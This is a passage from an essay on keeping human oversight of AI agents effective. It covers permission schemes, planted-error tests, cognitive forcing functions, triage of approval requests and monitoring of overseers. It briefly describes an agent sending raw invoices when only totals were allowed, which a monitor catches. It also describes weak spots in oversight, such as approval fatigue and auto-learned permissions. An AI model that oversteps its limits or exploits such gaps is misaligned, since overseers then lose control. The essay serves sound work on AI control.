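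Their remedy is to do more of the overseeing before the agent acts. The leader writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she looks at the pattern of what it did and revises the document. For example, after seeing the week's refusals, she might add that students' requests come before journalists'.

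*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would match an agent's permissions to the stakes and to how easily someone could reverse a mistake. An agent could have standing permission for routine work. For high-stakes work, its permission would last only as long as the task and might also need a person's approval. If the agent passed part of the job to a second agent, it could hand over only the permissions that part required. The paper warns that overseers who receive verification requests too often may start approving them by reflex.

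Neither proposal has been tested as a whole, but there is evidence that software can enforce limits a user has set without the user having to stay alert. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* presents a monitor that records where the contents of each file came from. If a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, the monitor can detect that a harmless-looking attachment contains the raw invoices. When the monitor could block actions, unsafe effects fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one agent, and the agent completed slightly less of its legitimate work.

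Limits on an agent need upkeep. Anthropic describes running its coding agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A user who tires of this may turn the sandbox off, as many users have done with approval prompts. Baum and colleagues also concede that written limits and inspection records can satisfy a regulator while nobody reads what the agent did. Their method requires the principal to keep inspecting and revising, and a busy research leader may well soon stop.

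### Stating the aim and leaving the means open

In command by intent, a superior states the aim of an order and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it. This is meant to prevent the loss of information that Crozier saw when people at the top decide matters they can't observe. It also gives subordinates a reason to look for better solutions, since nobody is likely to overrule them on the details.

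The Prussian army developed the practice in the nineteenth century, and its chief of staff Helmuth von Moltke became its best-known advocate. The historian Martin van Creveld made an influential case for it in *Command in War* (1985). He argued that when a commander is short of information, organising the army so that its units need less from the centre has generally worked better than trying to gather more information at the centre.

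One of his cases is the American army in Vietnam, where helicopters let senior officers watch a battle from above. A company commander under fire could have his battalion, brigade and division commanders circling overhead, all wanting him to explain what was happening. Their attempts to keep control took up the attention of the only commander who could see the fighting up close.

Historical cases can't isolate the effect of command, because armies also differ in training, weapons and opponents. Critics also say that admirers have idealised the German record. In 1870 General Steinmetz used his freedom to attack at Spicheren before Moltke wanted a battle, which disrupted Moltke's plan. Letting subordinates choose the means also doesn't help if the aim is bad.

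Baum and colleagues trace the civilian version of this approach to the management writer Peter Drucker, whose manager sets goals and constraints beforehand, stays out of the way during the work and assesses the result. They point out that this relies on the subordinate having learned his profession's unwritten expectations, and on the manager being able to ask him whether he sees why a task matters. They think neither is reliably true of an AI agent, so the principal must spell out more of what she wants. They may be underrating how much current models learn from human writing. But a principal who leaves an expectation unstated won't know whether her agent has learned it until the agent acts.

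### Practising without the machine

The remedy for lost skill is to keep doing some of the work by hand. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allowed, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in handling errors. A rule from later that year has required US airlines since 2019 to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand without a reliable airspeed reading, the two tasks at which the crew of Air France flight 447 failed.

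The effect of this training is hard to measure because fatal airline accidents are too rare for a change in their number to mean much. Hand-flying alone is probably the wrong exercise for experienced pilots, since those in Casner and colleagues' study had more trouble navigating without the computer than steering by hand.

There is better evidence that a short spell of manual work restores attention. Mitchell and colleagues base their proposal to rotate people between tasks partly on a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy. People in a flight simulation watched over an automatic engine monitor while doing two other tasks, and at first they missed most of its failures. Some of them then did the monitoring themselves for ten minutes. When the automation took over again, they noticed significantly more of its failures than people who had left the monitoring to it throughout. The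 experiment tested attention within a few hours, so it can't show whether such spells preserve a skill for years.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system should occasionally give people tasks that an AI agent would do more efficiently, so that they keep their skills. But if a doctor finds fewer growths without AI, her patients get a worse examination on the days she practises without it. She could practise on recorded examinations instead, much as pilots practise in simulators.

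### Planting errors

Someone could check whether the manager still reads what she signs by slipping a bad letter into her pile. Airports run this kind of test with X-ray images. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. This measures the screener's attention and also makes images of weapons less rare.

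Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the second effect in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), a follow-up to their study of rare items. Several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed. But people missed fewer rare targets after brief retraining periods in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they had been right. Wolfe and colleagues also found that rarity mainly affects how willing people are to report a target, and hardly affects how well they can see one. So the retraining probably also produces more false alarms, which at an airport means opening more harmless bags.

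Mitchell and colleagues propose the same test for people who oversee AI agents. If an overseer misses a planted error, her employer could give her a break, a different task or more training. The planted command must be unable to run, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

A few tests prove little, because an overseer who catches only 74 per cent of errors still has a one-in-twenty chance of catching ten planted ones in a row. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the same person invents them all. And an overseer who has seen forty false emergencies may assume that a real one is false too.

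### Making people think first

Another remedy is to slow the overseer down on purpose. An interface can make her record her own judgement before it shows the AI system's, or make her wait for the system's answer. Psychologists call these features cognitive forcing functions, and they are meant to interrupt automation bias.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three of these devices with two designs that only explained the AI system's advice, and with no AI at all. The devices significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes. If a company lets its users choose, they will probably choose the least effective designs.

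*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports a worse result from a later experiment, in which some people had to write their own response before they saw the AI system's. Writing first did not reduce the harm that false AI answers did to the quality of their work. When they no longer had to write first, they relied on the AI more. The researchers suggest that people were saving effort after a tiring requirement. If so, a requirement meant to keep people in control of one task can make them less careful on the next.

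The two experiments used different tasks, and writing a whole response takes more effort than making a choice, but both suggest adding friction to only a few decisions. The second study proposes adding it only when the AI system does not show high confidence, and Tomašev and colleagues would increase it as uncertainty rises. Neither rule helps when the system is confident but wrong.

### Redesigning 600 requests

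The engineer with 600 approval requests a day and six hours to review them could combine several of these remedies. She first needs to know how many requests matter. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million agent actions and judged 0.8 per cent irreversible, or about five in 600. But those were actions of all kinds, and the ones that prompt an approval request are probably riskier. Suppose 30 of her requests are costly, irreversible or hard to classify.

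*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives an order for the sorting. Software first blocks whatever is on a forbidden list, then allows whatever is on a safe list, and sends everything else to a person. Her day might then look like this:

| Kind of action | Requests | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files, running tests in a separate copy | 430 | The agent goes ahead and logs the action |
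| Changes she can undo | 130 | The agent goes ahead, and she reviews them together later |
| Actions on the forbidden list | 10 | The software blocks them |
| Everything else | 30 | The agent waits for her decision |

She can spend eight minutes on each of the 30, which takes four hours. She spends one of the two remaining hours on the 130 reversible changes. In the other, she picks 20 of the 560 automatic actions at random and checks each for three minutes.

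The 30 prompts can also include more information. In the experiment with the invoice monitor, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests, compared with 24.2 per cent for those whose prompt restated the user's restrictions and showed what the action would lead to. The more detailed prompts took a median of 33 seconds to judge, instead of 16. At that speed, 600 prompts would take her five and a half hours, but 30 take only 17 minutes. She would probably do worse than the volunteers, because few of her requests are unsafe.

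A dangerous request had a one-in-five chance of getting a proper check under the old rule, whereas now it gets one only if the lists flag it for her. She therefore gains as long as the lists flag more than a fifth of dangerous requests, which is a low threshold.

She gives up the power to stop 560 actions before they happen. If the safe list wrongly includes a dangerous command, she will find out afterwards or not at all. Her random check has a one-in-28 chance of catching any particular action. If the same mistake happens every day, she has about an even chance of finding it within 20 working days. She can therefore use the check to correct a bad list, but it will rarely prevent the first accident.

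The arrangement can also stop working. If the agent's work doubles, 60 requests at eight minutes each take eight hours, and she will start to skim again unless the agent has to wait. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle category in which the agent announces an action and the user has, for example, 30 seconds to cancel it. While she is at lunch, that gives her control in name only. The guide also suggests that a system could learn to stop asking about whatever its user always approves. If she has been approving requests without reading them, the system would gain permanent permission for actions she never checked.

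### Who watches the overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues' inventory includes several ways to measure whether an overseer is still paying attention. An employer could track whether she spends less time on each review while approving just as much, or whether she disagrees with the agent less often as the day goes on. The researchers devised two of the measures themselves: whether she asks for more information when the stakes rise, and whether the agent's style changes as she tires.

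They did not test either of these, or the inventory as a whole. They also list enforced breaks, shifts, and a rule that nobody should approve work they benefit from. These practices are common in other jobs, and the last would have addressed a weakness in the certification of the 737 MAX. It is unknown how much any of them improves the oversight of AI agents.

One objection is that watching the overseers repeats the problem one level up, because their boss now has a screen of figures to read and can lose attention too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and subject to Goodhart's law. If a company rewards longer reviews, an overseer can leave a request open without reading it. A conscientious overseer may also resent the distrust and put in less effort.

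The objection is weaker for planted errors, because the boss knows the right answers in advance and doesn't have to judge the agent's work. If an overseer handles 600 requests a month and 20 of them are tests, the boss has 20 results to read. A director above ten such bosses could repeat one test from each. Each level has less to check than the one below it, so the chain can end with someone who has time to do the checking.

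### When not to delegate

None of these remedies is available when an agent acts faster than anyone can intervene, its mistakes are permanent, and nobody can say in advance what it must not do. Bainbridge thought nobody should build a plant whose failures are unacceptable and too fast to stop. Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about high-risk AI agents. The principal should put off using such an agent until she can express her limits in a form it follows, inspect what it did, and correct it in time.

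People who do the work by hand also make mistakes, sometimes more or worse ones than a machine would. So a principal who refuses to delegate until a machine is perfect may keep a process that gives her even less effective control.

The research leader can often delegate part of the job. She could let her agent sort messages and draft replies, but send the replies herself. She could also keep unpublished manuscripts on a computer the agent can't reach. If 50 drafts a day are too many to read, she can have the agent draft only the ten replies she would otherwise put off.
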